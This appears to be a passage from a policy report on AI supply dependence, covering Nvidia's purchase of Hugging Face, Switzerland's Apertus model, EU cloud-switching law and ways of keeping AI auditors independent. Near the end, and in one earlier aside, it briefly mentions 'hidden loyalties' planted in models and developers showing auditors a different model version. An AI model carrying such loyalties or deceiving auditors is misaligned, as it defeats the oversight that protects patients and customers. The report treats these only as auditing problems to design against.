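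Nvidia also gained influence over llama.cpp's code for Vulkan, a standard way of programming graphics chips from any manufacturer. Nvidia made almost none of the changes to that code before late 2024 and about half of them by 2026. One of its contributions used a feature found only on Nvidia's hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all manufacturers could follow. Such work improves the software for many users, but it can also make the neutral code run best on chips from Nvidia, the dominant manufacturer.

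The companies that release models do little of the work needed to make them run. Lee and colleagues looked at 69 model families with at least five accepted changes each. The typical model developer had contributed none of these changes, and developers together accounted for 6.7% of the work. The core team did 34.4%, and people whose employers the researchers couldn't identify did 30.2%.

This work matters because a new model must go through several steps before the hospital can use it. Its developer usually uploads the weights to Hugging Face in the format used by Hugging Face's own software library. llama.cpp reads a different format, GGUF, which stores the weights and the information needed to interpret them in one file. A script converts the first format into the second. If the model has a new design, someone has to extend both the script and the code that runs the model. The user then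 downloads the converted file, often through a built-in option that fetches it from Hugging Face.

The maintainers of these steps influence which new models work first, which chips run them well and where users look for them. They can do this without forbidding anything, because most people use whatever works without effort. Much of this influence became concentrated in one company in February 2026, when Gerganov and his core team joined Hugging Face. Their own small company had early investors but no lasting income to pay for maintenance. Lee and colleagues propose public funding for such work, and rules requiring developers of large open-weight models to supply tested code and conversion scripts.

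The word "captured" in their title overstates their evidence. They show that a few organisations could steer local AI, but report no case in which Hugging Face blocked a rival or harmed users. Counting accepted changes also gives a small correction the same weight as a major redesign. And llama.cpp's licence allows anyone to copy the project and continue it independently, though few hospitals have the skill and money to maintain a copy.

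The hospital can cheaply protect the model it already uses by storing the original weights, the converted file and the version of the software that runs them. No change at Hugging Face could then stop its system, but it would still depend on others for security fixes and its next model.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* divides this into $11.9 billion for the company and roughly $1 billion in shares to keep its staff. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, and according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), more than 200,000 companies use it. Before the deal, Lee and colleagues noted that Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it did not want one dominant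 investor to influence its decisions.

If the purchase goes through, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will own the main site for downloading open-weight models and employ the core developers of a program that can run those models on rival chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will accept models from every developer and support other companies' hardware, and that "Nvidia compute will not be required". Critics cited by The Indian Express replied that Nvidia could keep these promises and still arrange for models to run fastest on its own chips. The Vulkan contributions show how that might happen without anyone breaking a rule.

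Nvidia also has reasons to behave well. It sells more chips when more people run AI, and developers could move to another host if it mistreated them. It could also give llama.cpp and its file format the steady funding they lacked. But moving three million models and changing the habits of 18 million users would take time, and a chief executive's promise is weaker protection than a condition a regulator can enforce.

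Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve it. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports, citing two unnamed people, that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Officials routinely ask such questions about large mergers, and the inquiry may lead to nothing.

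### Switzerland's public model

A country can go further and train a model itself. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It has two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 specialised chips, and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling.

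Apertus is more open than an open-weight model has to be. The team published its training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the final parameters, so outsiders can inspect how the model came to behave as it does. This could make the hidden loyalties discussed earlier easier to find. Few customers could inspect the model themselves, but a university or public auditor could do it for them.

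Both universities are federal institutions funded mainly with public money, and ETH Zurich runs CSCS, so Swiss taxpayers probably bear most of the cost. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* names Swisscom, a majority state-owned telecoms company, as a strategic partner. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* lists three researchers as the project's leaders, Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich and Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL. They have published the principles they trained the model to follow. Patients and other users can read those principles, but Arnstein's ladder ranks being informed well below sharing in the decision.

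Critics attacked Apertus within weeks of its release, and some users called it unusable. Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr* reports that version 1.5, from July 2026, has narrowed the gap to its competitors but is still held back by weaknesses in important tasks. People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September, but downloads are a poor measure of use. Oleg Lavrovsky, the head of the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred adapted versions. He says the team never meant it to compete with ChatGPT. Judged instead as a base for others to adapt, it has had some success, though 70 known deployments is few for a national project.

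Some Apertus users have work they don't want to send abroad. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), and medical researchers have built a specialised model on it. These jobs need confidentiality and a decent command of several languages more than the strongest model. Apertus might be a good backup for summarising records at a hospital in Ticino, but the hospital would need to test it for triage as it would any other model.

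The current Apertus model also has fairly diverse suppliers. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that more than ten companies host it, including Swisscom and Infomaniak. Schlag told a conference in Zurich that Switzerland could not take access to foreign AI for granted, and Blick gives the June shutdown of Anthropic's models as the leading example. Schlag's team is now training Apertus 2.0, which will be the largest model it can train on its own computers, and plans to release it in 2027.

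Those computers contain Nvidia's chips. The code that trained Apertus also builds on Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open software for training large models, and the team distributes the results through Hugging Face. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, Apertus will rely on one American company for its processors, part of its training software and its main channel of distribution. The team can keep using its copy of Megatron-LM and could host its files elsewhere within days, but it could not replace thousands of chips so easily. An American export restriction on new chips would limit how far Apertus could grow.

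Version 1.5 also had the problem that Lee and colleagues describe. Its new design required modified versions of two common software packages, so other tools did not recognise it. One user made a text-only copy in the older format, which works with llama.cpp and similar programs, and explained the problem in a model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B Text*. Although the Swiss team had published everything, people could not run the new text model in their usual software until this volunteer converted it.

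Public ownership changes who holds power over a model but does not remove that power. A government could end funding, press the universities to change how the model treats a political subject, or monitor people who use a service on public servers. Voters, parliaments and courts offer some protection that a company's customers lack. But they protect citizens better than foreigners, such as the team in Singapore that adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, and have often been slow to protect critics of those in office.

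Users of a publicly funded model are much more independent if they run their own copy than if they connect to one run by a public institution. CSCS offers Swiss academics a connection to Apertus on its machines, and researchers who use it depend on CSCS much as they would on a company. Bajour, an online newspaper in Basel, downloaded the model instead. Its journalists run it in their newsroom to search the debates of the cantonal parliament for politicians who have contradicted themselves, and they don't need anyone's permission to do so. If they had to send their searches to a government server, officials could see whom the newspaper was investigating and could cut off its access.

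## What must be portable, and what does the law require?

The journalists in Basel can keep using Apertus because its makers published the whole model. A hospital that rents a closed model can't take the model with it when it changes supplier, so it has to make everything else it takes work with a different one. Portability is the ability to move data, settings and other working materials to another supplier and use them there. Laws and contracts tend to guarantee a customer's right to take these materials more firmly than its ability to use them elsewhere.

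### What a departing customer needs

The table covers the materials behind the hospital's three tools. The last column follows EU law, which lets a provider keep its trade secrets and intellectual property. Outside the EU, the answer depends mostly on the contract.

| Item | What the hospital can take | What it has to redo | What the provider may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Records and protocols, as ordinary files | Loading and checking them | Nothing that the hospital put in |
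| Logs | Requests, answers, dates and model versions, if anyone stored them | Very little | Security records and internal scores |
| Prompts | The text its own staff wrote | Wording that corrects the old model's faults | Instructions that the provider or vendor wrote |
| Memory | An agent's notes, as text | The new agent's use of them | The method for choosing which notes to recall |
| Tool definitions | Descriptions of each tool | Format, access keys and permissions | Connectors that the provider built |
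| Test sets | Cases and agreed answers | New cases for the new model's faults | The provider's own tests |
| Embeddings | The lists of numbers | All of them, from the original text | The model that computed them |
| Fine-tuned weights | Training examples, and the weights of an open model | The fine-tuning and its tests | The weights of a closed model |

The original documents matter most, because the hospital can recompute embeddings from them with any model. But an assistant often splits documents into short passages before storing them. If the export contains only those passages, without page numbers, version dates or a list of who may read each document, the hospital may not be able to reassemble its protocols.

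With logs, the hospital can send last winter's requests to a new model and compare its answers with the old ones. The provider may have deleted its copies to protect privacy, so the hospital should keep its own. It should also check what it may do with them, because fine-tuning a rival's model on years of saved answers could break the provider's terms, as xAI broke OpenAI's.

A hospital may not own the prompts its triage tool uses. If doctors complained that the tool misread a drug name, the vendor's engineers probably wrote the sentence in the prompt that fixed the error. Unless the contract gives the hospital that text, the vendor can take the correction away.

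An agent's memory may include notes the model wrote itself, such as a summary of how the discharge team likes its letters, and the export should contain those too. Tool definitions are fairly easy to translate, but someone has to check that the new agent cannot cancel appointments that the old one could only read.

Test sets are the easiest item to move and perhaps the most useful, because they show whether the rest of the move has worked. But if a model from the old provider marks the answers, the hospital will need another marker and will have to compare its marks with the doctors'.

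Even if a provider handed over the results of fine-tuning, they might be useless elsewhere. Providers can store them as an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works only with the model it adjusts.

### The Data Act's timetable for leaving

The European Union has detailed rules on leaving a cloud service. They form part of the Data Act, a regulation whose official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The rules have applied since 12 September 2025, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) says that they also cover contracts signed before then. A customer that wants to leave goes through three periods:

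1. Notice. The contract can demand at most two months.
2. Transition. The provider has up to 30 days to help complete the move, and must keep the service running meanwhile. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, it must explain why within 14 working days of the request, and can then take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.
3. Retrieval. For at least another 30 days the customer can collect its data. After a successful switch, the provider must then erase it.

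A customer that gives two months' notice can therefore count on about 90 days of continued service, which is enough for the 60-day migration in the earlier example. A team that needs a year, as the builders of the Homes for Ukraine replacement did, could use its right to extend.

The contract must also list every category of data and digital assets that the customer can take, and any internal data that the provider will withhold as trade secrets. The provider must warn customers about services that are very complex or costly to leave. A hospital can ask for the list and the warning before it signs, while it still has other bidders.

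From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. Until then, they may recover only costs directly linked to the switch. The best-known charge is for data egress, the transfer of data out of a provider's cloud. Ending this charge would save the hospital little on text. Ten million pages take up about 40 gigabytes, which would cost $4 to transfer at an illustrative ten cents a gigabyte. A hospital that stores medical scans in the cloud would save much more, because scans are far larger.

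The ban doesn't cover the customer's own work. Trading Center's *Amazon e Microsoft, Reuters anticipa nuovi vincoli UE* gives the example of a company that pays €120,000 a year and receives an equivalent offer for €108,000. If adapting and testing its software costs €30,000, the move takes two and a half years to pay for itself. If easier technical and contractual terms cut that cost to €18,000, the move pays for itself in a year and a half.

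The ban also doesn't cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Deloitte Legal notes that "proportionate" penalties remain possible and that the regulation's language versions leave some ambiguities. Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025) predicts disputes over these penalties and over clauses that reclaim past discounts. Suppose the hospital signs for three years at $600,000 a year and leaves after one. If the contract required it to pay the remaining $1.2 million and a court allowed this, the right to leave on two months' notice would be worth very little.

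A customer that uses two clouds side by side can also still be charged for egress after January 2027, though only at cost, because the regulation treats those transfers as a continuing activity rather than a one-off departure. The ban therefore helps customers who leave a provider more than those who use several at once.

### Why an export may not be enough

The old provider's technical duties depend on what it sells. A company that rents out bare servers and networks must take all reasonable measures in its power to help the customer reach "functional equivalence" with its new supplier. Functional equivalence means that, for features both services offer, the new one gives a materially comparable outcome in response to the same input.

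Providers of platforms and finished software have lighter duties. They must offer open interfaces free of charge, with enough information for others to write software that connects to them. If the EU publishes a common standard for their type of service, they must make their service compatible with it. If no such standard exists, they must export the customer's data on request in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format.

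The hospital's triage tool is finished software, so its vendor could comply by handing over a file with every patient's details and the ranking the tool gave. The hospital couldn't use that file to rank new patients. It needs the same symptoms to produce a materially comparable ranking, and the law requires that kind of result only when the customer rents bare infrastructure.

This is sensible because a provider cannot see inside a rival's systems and could not make a rival's model rank patients as its own does. But the strongest duty then applies where replacements are easiest to find, since one rented server is much like another, while customers who struggle to replace a model's behaviour get only a file.

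Exportable data includes what the customer entered and what its use of the service generated, but excludes the provider's protected assets. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, describes the digital assets a customer can take as essentially the content and intellectual property it uploaded. On that reading, the hospital could recover the examples it supplied for fine-tuning but not the closed model's adjusted parameters.

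Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from several duties, including the ban on switching charges, if they are not in the provider's general catalogue. Trial versions supplied for a limited time, and not for live work, are exempt from all the switching rules, but free tiers are not. A hospital offered a free pilot should find out which of these it is getting, because a "trial" that ranks real patients could create dependence before anyone has agreed terms for leaving.

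### Do the rules cover a rented model?

The switching rules apply to "data processing services", which give customers on-demand access over a network to shared, scalable computing resources, including software. The rules do not mention AI models, but a model offered through an API seems to fit, because customers share the provider's machines, can start using them without speaking to anyone and can send more requests whenever they need to. DLA Piper thinks most cloud software providers must comply. Goodwin is more cautious and says only certain software services are covered, depending on how they work and what part data plays in them.

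Coverage is therefore likely but open to argument. If an API stores neither prompts nor answers, its provider has almost nothing to export. The rules should be more useful to customers of a platform that holds their documents, agent memories and fine-tuned models.

The hospital has no contract with the company that supplies the model behind its tools, so it would have to exercise its rights against the tools' vendors. The vendors, as that company's customers, would have their own right to switch. If a vendor preferred to keep the model, the hospital's only remedy under these rules would be to leave the vendor.

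The timetable also starts only when the customer asks to leave. A customer whose provider has withdrawn the service does not get 90 days, so the timetable could hardly have helped a European hospital that lost Fable 5 overnight in June 2026.

Some details may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks them in the regulation's text. The proposal would, among other things, lighten the duties for customised services and smaller providers under older contracts. A customer with such a contract should check the text in force before relying on a switching right.

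### Four levels of protection from foreign control

A right to leave a provider is of limited use if every alternative provider answers to the same foreign government. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, proposed on 3 June 2026, tries to address this. According to the Commission, three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The proposal would support new data centres and research and set conditions for the cloud services that public bodies buy.

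Those conditions come in four "Union assurance levels". Inside Global Tech (2026), a legal blog, explains that nearly every cloud provider serving the public sector would have to meet level 1. Member states would assess which activities need more protection because they contribute to "the preservation of public order". The table lists some of the conditions in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The shares are the Commission's expectations, which Digital Magazin cites from the news site netzpolitik.org.

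| Level | Main conditions | Expected share of public data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has an EU establishment; equipment and data stay in the EU unless the public body requires otherwise | 70% |
| 2 | Staff also work in the EU; a foreign-controlled provider must have safeguards against foreign shutdown and access to data | 20% |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens; no foreign control, with an exception for countries that the Commission recognises | 9% |
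| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or of its software's development, and no exception | 1% |

Protection against a foreign shutdown begins at level 2. A provider under foreign control would have to show that it had legal, technical and organisational measures to stop a foreign state or company from interrupting or degrading the service. Its owners could not make it apply foreign sanctions unless EU or national law accepted them. It would also have to block remote features that could disrupt its software, and have a migration plan for important foreign components in case another country restricted them.

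These measures could help, because an American official cannot stop a service simply by calling headquarters if European staff hold the access keys and can run it without the parent company. But the American parent would still have to obey American law. Under an order like the one against Fable 5, it could face penalties at home for letting the service continue and lose its European certificate for stopping it. An audit can test whether the European staff are able to keep the service running, but not whether the parent's directors would let them. Keeping the current version running also would not guarantee access to the next one.

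Level 4 removes more of this risk by excluding foreign control of the software. It does not remove dependence on foreign chips, because the annex's criteria do not cover hardware. A level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia processors, so Digital Magazin overstates level 4 when it describes it as full European control from hardware to software.

### Would the proposal change who supplies Europe?

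Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, that the proposed law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build an open European alternative. About 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1 without the detailed risk assessment. Public bodies might then treat the minimum as all they are allowed to ask for. Level 2 would still admit "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large American companies, and the Commission could later let a foreign country into level 3.

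The expected shares support this criticism. Digital Magazin cites a senior EU official who said neither level 1 nor level 2 would change anything for Amazon and Google. If so, about 90% of public data would remain open to them. Even for the rest, the draft gives authorities no guidance on moving from Amazon or Microsoft to a European provider.

The Commission could reply that it wants to protect the most sensitive work, and that a tax office's public web pages don't need the same protection as its tax records. That is a good reason to have several levels, but a weaker defence of how activities might be divided among them. Alexandra Geese, a Green politician, objected that the Commission recommends only level 2 for courts, police and border guards. If a foreign government could interrupt those services, it would have a strong hold over the state.

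Irion and Warso want the law to make using several suppliers the default, whereas the draft offers this only as an option to consider. They also prefer open-source software and want the assessment to cover critical hardware. Requiring several suppliers would address dependence more directly than a rule about nationality, since a hospital can be as locked in to a French company as to an American one. But it would cost more to run, and the suppliers would still have to be ones that no single government could shut off.

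The European Parliament has begun to amend the proposal. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, who lead the work in two committees, presented a joint draft on 11 November. They want a certified cloud to mean the same thing in every country, to prevent what they call "sovereignty washing". The committees provisionally plan to vote in mid-March 2027, and the full Parliament in April. Parliament must then agree on a text with the member states.

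The draft report would replace much of the member states' discretion with a common list. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, critical health information, social security and tax records would need level 3, and defence and intelligence work would need level 4. A country could depart from the list only if it notified the Commission and documented its risk assessment. Private operators in critical sectors such as energy would also have to assess which of their activities need more than level 1. The draft is looser than the Commission's text on some points, such as allowing staff who live in the EU but are not citizens.

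It would also give organisations six months to leave a platform that doesn't comply. Other migrations suggest this is too short for complicated systems. The Pentagon's contractors had not finished removing Claude after 180 days, and Britain expects just the tender for its next NHS data platform to take about 18 months. A hospital forced to move its records in six months might choose whichever compliant supplier could start first, and sign whatever terms that supplier offered. techUK, which represents British technology companies and opposes parts of the draft, says European suppliers could not meet the sudden demand. Its members could lose business under the law, but the Commission's own figures on EU providers make the concern plausible.

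### What would it cost?

ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports the highest published cost estimate, €115 billion over ten years, from the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank. That is more than six times the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the research. Those companies stand to lose contracts if the law is strict.

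The funding is a reason to check what the figure includes. Up to €80 billion of it is the cost to private companies, which depends largely on whether the EU extends the restrictions to sectors such as banking and energy. The remaining €35 billion or so is roughly twice the Commission's upper figure. Some companies would also spend part of the money even without the restrictions. Gartner research cited by ITPro found that a fifth of European workloads are already moving to local clouds.

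ECIPE's main point about the expense is still a good one. It attributes 69% of the law's impact to redesigning software and rewriting code, which fits the evidence that the work around a system costs more to move than the data. But the estimate can also be used to argue for reducing dependence, because if leaving American clouds would cost €115 billion, European customers are already very dependent on them. Policymakers have to decide how much of that cost is worth paying now to avoid a forced move later, and they can't decide that from a total that leaves out the losses from a shutdown.

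### Obligations for the largest cloud companies

The EU is also considering duties for Amazon and Microsoft in particular. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing. Two concern whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure are gatekeepers, and the third concerns whether the DMA can deal effectively with unfair practices in the cloud market.

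The headline of The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) overstates the Commission's findings of 25 June, which were preliminary. Neither service meets the DMA's automatic thresholds for users and revenue, so the Commission relied on their lasting position and on costs that make it hard for customers to change platform. At the end of November, Reuters reported that the Commission was preparing to designate both. TechRadar reported in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* that the decision was a few weeks away.

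If the Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon, they will have six months to comply with rules on interoperability, customer lock-in and favouring their own products, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. AWS says that the market is already competitive and that the Data Act covers much of this. The two laws do overlap, but the Data Act gives every customer a way to leave, while the DMA could stop the two largest companies from making leaving unattractive. The investigations concern cloud services and would not by themselves make a model portable, but they could help AI customers if they made it easier to use one company's model with another's storage and databases.

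### The American approach

The United States has relied more on its power as a buyer. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22, which told federal agencies buying AI to protect themselves against lock-in through contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer from the supplier, and clear licensing and pricing. It also barred suppliers from using an agency's non-public data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum does not apply to national-security systems.

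These instructions go further than the Data Act by mentioning the portability of models as well as data. But they bind only the agencies, so a supplier can decline to hand over a closed model, leaving the agency to choose between the portability clause and the product. Outsiders normally have no right to enforce memoranda of this kind. Lock-in can still lead an agency to renew, as with the health department's interim Claude contract after the OneGov offer.

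### Terms to ask for, and a test of whether they work

A contract can fill some of the gaps that the law leaves. The hospital should ask its vendors for these terms, and require them to obtain matching ones from the model's provider:

- Regular copies, in agreed formats, of source data, logs, prompts, agent memory, tool definitions, test cases and training examples, throughout the contract and not only at its end.
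- Permission to use the old model's answers to test, and where possible to train, a replacement.
- Ownership or a permanent licence for prompts and code written for the hospital.
- At least 90 days' notice before the provider retires a model or ends the service for its own reasons, with the old version still running.
- A right to extend the service during a move at the existing price, and a cap on early-termination penalties.
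- Help with the handover at a rate fixed in advance.

No contract can oblige a provider to defy a government order, and a small hospital may not get every term unless it buys jointly with others.

Good terms still don't prove that the hospital could leave. A rehearsal with a second model shows whether a prepared backup takes over. An exit test shows whether the hospital could build a replacement from the materials it is able to take away. It could run one before each renewal, while it can still negotiate:

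1. Doctors decide in advance how well a replacement must perform, and how many days the hospital could manage without any tool.
2. The hospital requests an export through the ordinary procedure, without special help from the vendor's engineers.
3. Engineers who didn't build the present tool receive the export. They have no access to the old account.
4. They rebuild the tool on another provider's model and record the time, the cost and everything that was missing.
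5. The hospital runs the replacement on its test cases, and nurses use it in a simulated shift.

The test needs enough cases to mean something. Suppose the doctors will accept a tool that misses no more than 1% of urgent patients. If a replacement really missed 1%, the chance that it would get through 300 urgent cases without a miss is

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

300 urgent cases without a miss would be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 1%. A perfect score on 30 cases would be much weaker evidence, because a tool that missed one urgent patient in ten would still achieve it about 4% of the time. To show that the replacement meets the same standard for women with chest pain, the hospital would need about 300 urgent cases from that group alone. It may have to collect them over several years or pool cases with other hospitals.

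The hospital then compares the time its engineers needed with the time it would have. If they took 60 days, the hospital passes the test for a planned departure, because the Data Act gives it about 90 days of continued service. It fails by 53 days if the service could stop overnight and the nurses could manage with the printed protocol for only a week.

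## Who should oversee AI providers, and what keeps the overseers independent?

An exit test measures how long the hospital would need to leave its provider. It can't show whether somebody tampered with the model in training or whether the developer failed to disclose a failed safety test. It also does little for patients, who have no contract to end. To protect them, somebody outside the AI company has to see its records. In Burnat and Davidson's model, an independent audit protected them well unless the vendor had captured the auditor.

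Plural oversight is supervision by several bodies that differ in who appoints, pays and informs them. It makes capture harder, because a provider that wins over one body still faces the others. A government that wants to use oversight to punish a company faces the same obstacle.

### What should differ between overseers

Suppose three bodies oversee the model behind the hospital's triage tool: a government safety agency, a private auditor, and a council that represents hospitals and patients. Whether they are really independent depends on the following.

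- Who appoints them. If the health minister names both the head of the agency and most of the council, one person controls two of the three bodies.
- Who pays them. An auditor that lives on the provider's fees has a reason to keep the provider happy, and a council that needs a new grant every year has a reason to please whoever awards it.
- What access they have. An overseer that sees only the test results the provider selected can't find what the provider left out. A search for hidden loyalties may require the training data.
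- Who may publish. If the provider can suppress a finding, customers never learn of it. Some details would help attackers, so somebody other than the provider should decide what to withhold.
- Who may halt a deployment. Without this power, the provider can ignore the findings. With it, the overseer becomes more valuable to capture, and a sudden halt could hurt patients if the hospital has no fallback.

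### Three overseers, three voting rules

Suppose the three bodies vote on whether a provider may deploy a new model. Each has a 20% chance of being under the provider's control, in which case it approves an unsafe model. Otherwise it notices the danger and refuses. Each also has a 10% chance of refusing a safe model by mistake. Assume for now that these events are all independent.

If all three must approve, an unsafe model gets through only when the provider controls all of them:

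0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

A sound model gets through only when none of them makes a mistake, so the chance of a wrongful refusal is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1%

If two approvals are enough, an unsafe model gets through when the provider controls at least two overseers. The same formula gives the chance that at least two refuse a sound model:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

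If one approval is enough, the overseers approve an unsafe model 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³) and wrongly refuse a safe one 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

A single overseer would wrongly approve 20% of unsafe models and wrongly refuse 10% of sound ones. The majority rule lowers both error rates, while each of the other two rules lowers one and raises the other.

Whether to require all three approvals depends on how much harm wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals do. Compared with requiring a majority, requiring unanimity prevents 9.6 wrongful approvals for every 100 unsafe models but causes 24.3 more wrongful refusals for every 100 sound ones. If one model in ten is unsafe, unanimity is worth requiring only when a wrongful approval does at least 23 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A wrongful approval could plausibly do that much harm if the model might help someone make a biological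 weapon. For an ordinary update to the triage tool, a majority is probably better, because a wrongful refusal could leave the chest-pain fault in place for months.

Requiring unanimity is also risky when a government wants to block a company, which is a practical concern given the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic. Suppose each overseer has a 20% chance of serving such a government. Even if the overseers made no honest mistakes, the government could stop a sound model 48.8% of the time if all three had to approve it, compared with 10.4% under the majority rule.

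All these figures get worse if the overseers share a weakness. Suppose one ministry funds all three, and there is a 10% chance that the provider gains control of them all through the ministry. Keep each overseer's total risk of capture at 20%, so that in the remaining cases each has an 11.1% chance of being captured separately. With unanimity, an unsafe model now gets through about 10.1% of the time:

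0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

This is nearly 13 times the original figure, although no single overseer has become easier to capture.

Shared information can do as much damage as shared funding. Suppose the overseers have separate funders but all rely on a safety report that the provider wrote, and there is a 15% chance that the report hides the danger. If it does, even honest overseers would approve the unsafe model. If approval had to be unanimous, the model would get through 15.7% of the time (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.008). Adding overseers who rely on the same report could never bring this below 15%.

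| Approvals needed | Sound model refused | Unsafe model approved: independent overseers | Unsafe model approved: shared funder | Unsafe model approved: shared report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 27.1% | 0.8% | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 10.4% | 13.1% | 23.8% |
| Any one | 0.1% | 48.8% | 36.8% | 56.5% |

A shared funder lowers the figure in the last row because the overseers then tend to be captured together, so all three are honest more often. The probabilities are invented, and real overseers would also miss some dangers through honest mistakes. But the example suggests that paying to give one overseer its own access to the model may achieve more than paying for a fourth overseer who reads the same report.

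### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Good evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from a two-year randomised experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a certified firm that the plant chose and paid. The rules had sensible safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so auditors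 were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
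3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system and found that the auditors there had been hiding a great deal of pollution. The auditors reported only 7% of plants above the legal limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found 59% above it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29%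 of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

Under the new system, the rate of false compliance was about 80% lower, at roughly 5%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

The same auditors reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose or paid them, so the improvement did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the researchers found a similar effect when they compared each auditor's reports under the two systems.

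Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues offer weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors had been paid more but nobody had checked their work, plants could still have bribed them. If plants had kept choosing their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors business.

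### Would the same changes work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply in other sectors. But the same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer picks its own auditor, since it can also prefer a lenient one. Gujarat's experience suggests that certifying and rotating auditors is not enough to prevent this.

An auditor's accuracy is much harder to measure in AI than in pollution control. Two competent laboratories measuring particulates from the same chimney should get similar results, but no instrument measures the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon. Two honest auditors might disagree about it, and if their pay depended on matching each other, they would have a reason to give the conventional answer. A regulator could instead test auditors on questions with known answers. For example, it could plant a hidden loyalty in a small model,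 as researchers have done in experiments, and see which auditors find it.

An AI developer also has more control over what an auditor sees than Gujarat's plants did. The plants knew when auditors would come and could run their filters that day, but the college staff came unannounced and could sample the chimney themselves. A developer could show the auditor a different version of the model from the one its own staff use. To rule this out, an auditor would need the right to inspect the developer's systems without notice.

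Finding enough auditors is also difficult. Gujarat had dozens of firms to assign at random, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage for advanced AI, because ordinary auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. If only two firms were qualified, random assignment would often give a developer the same auditor again, and the auditor would know this was likely.

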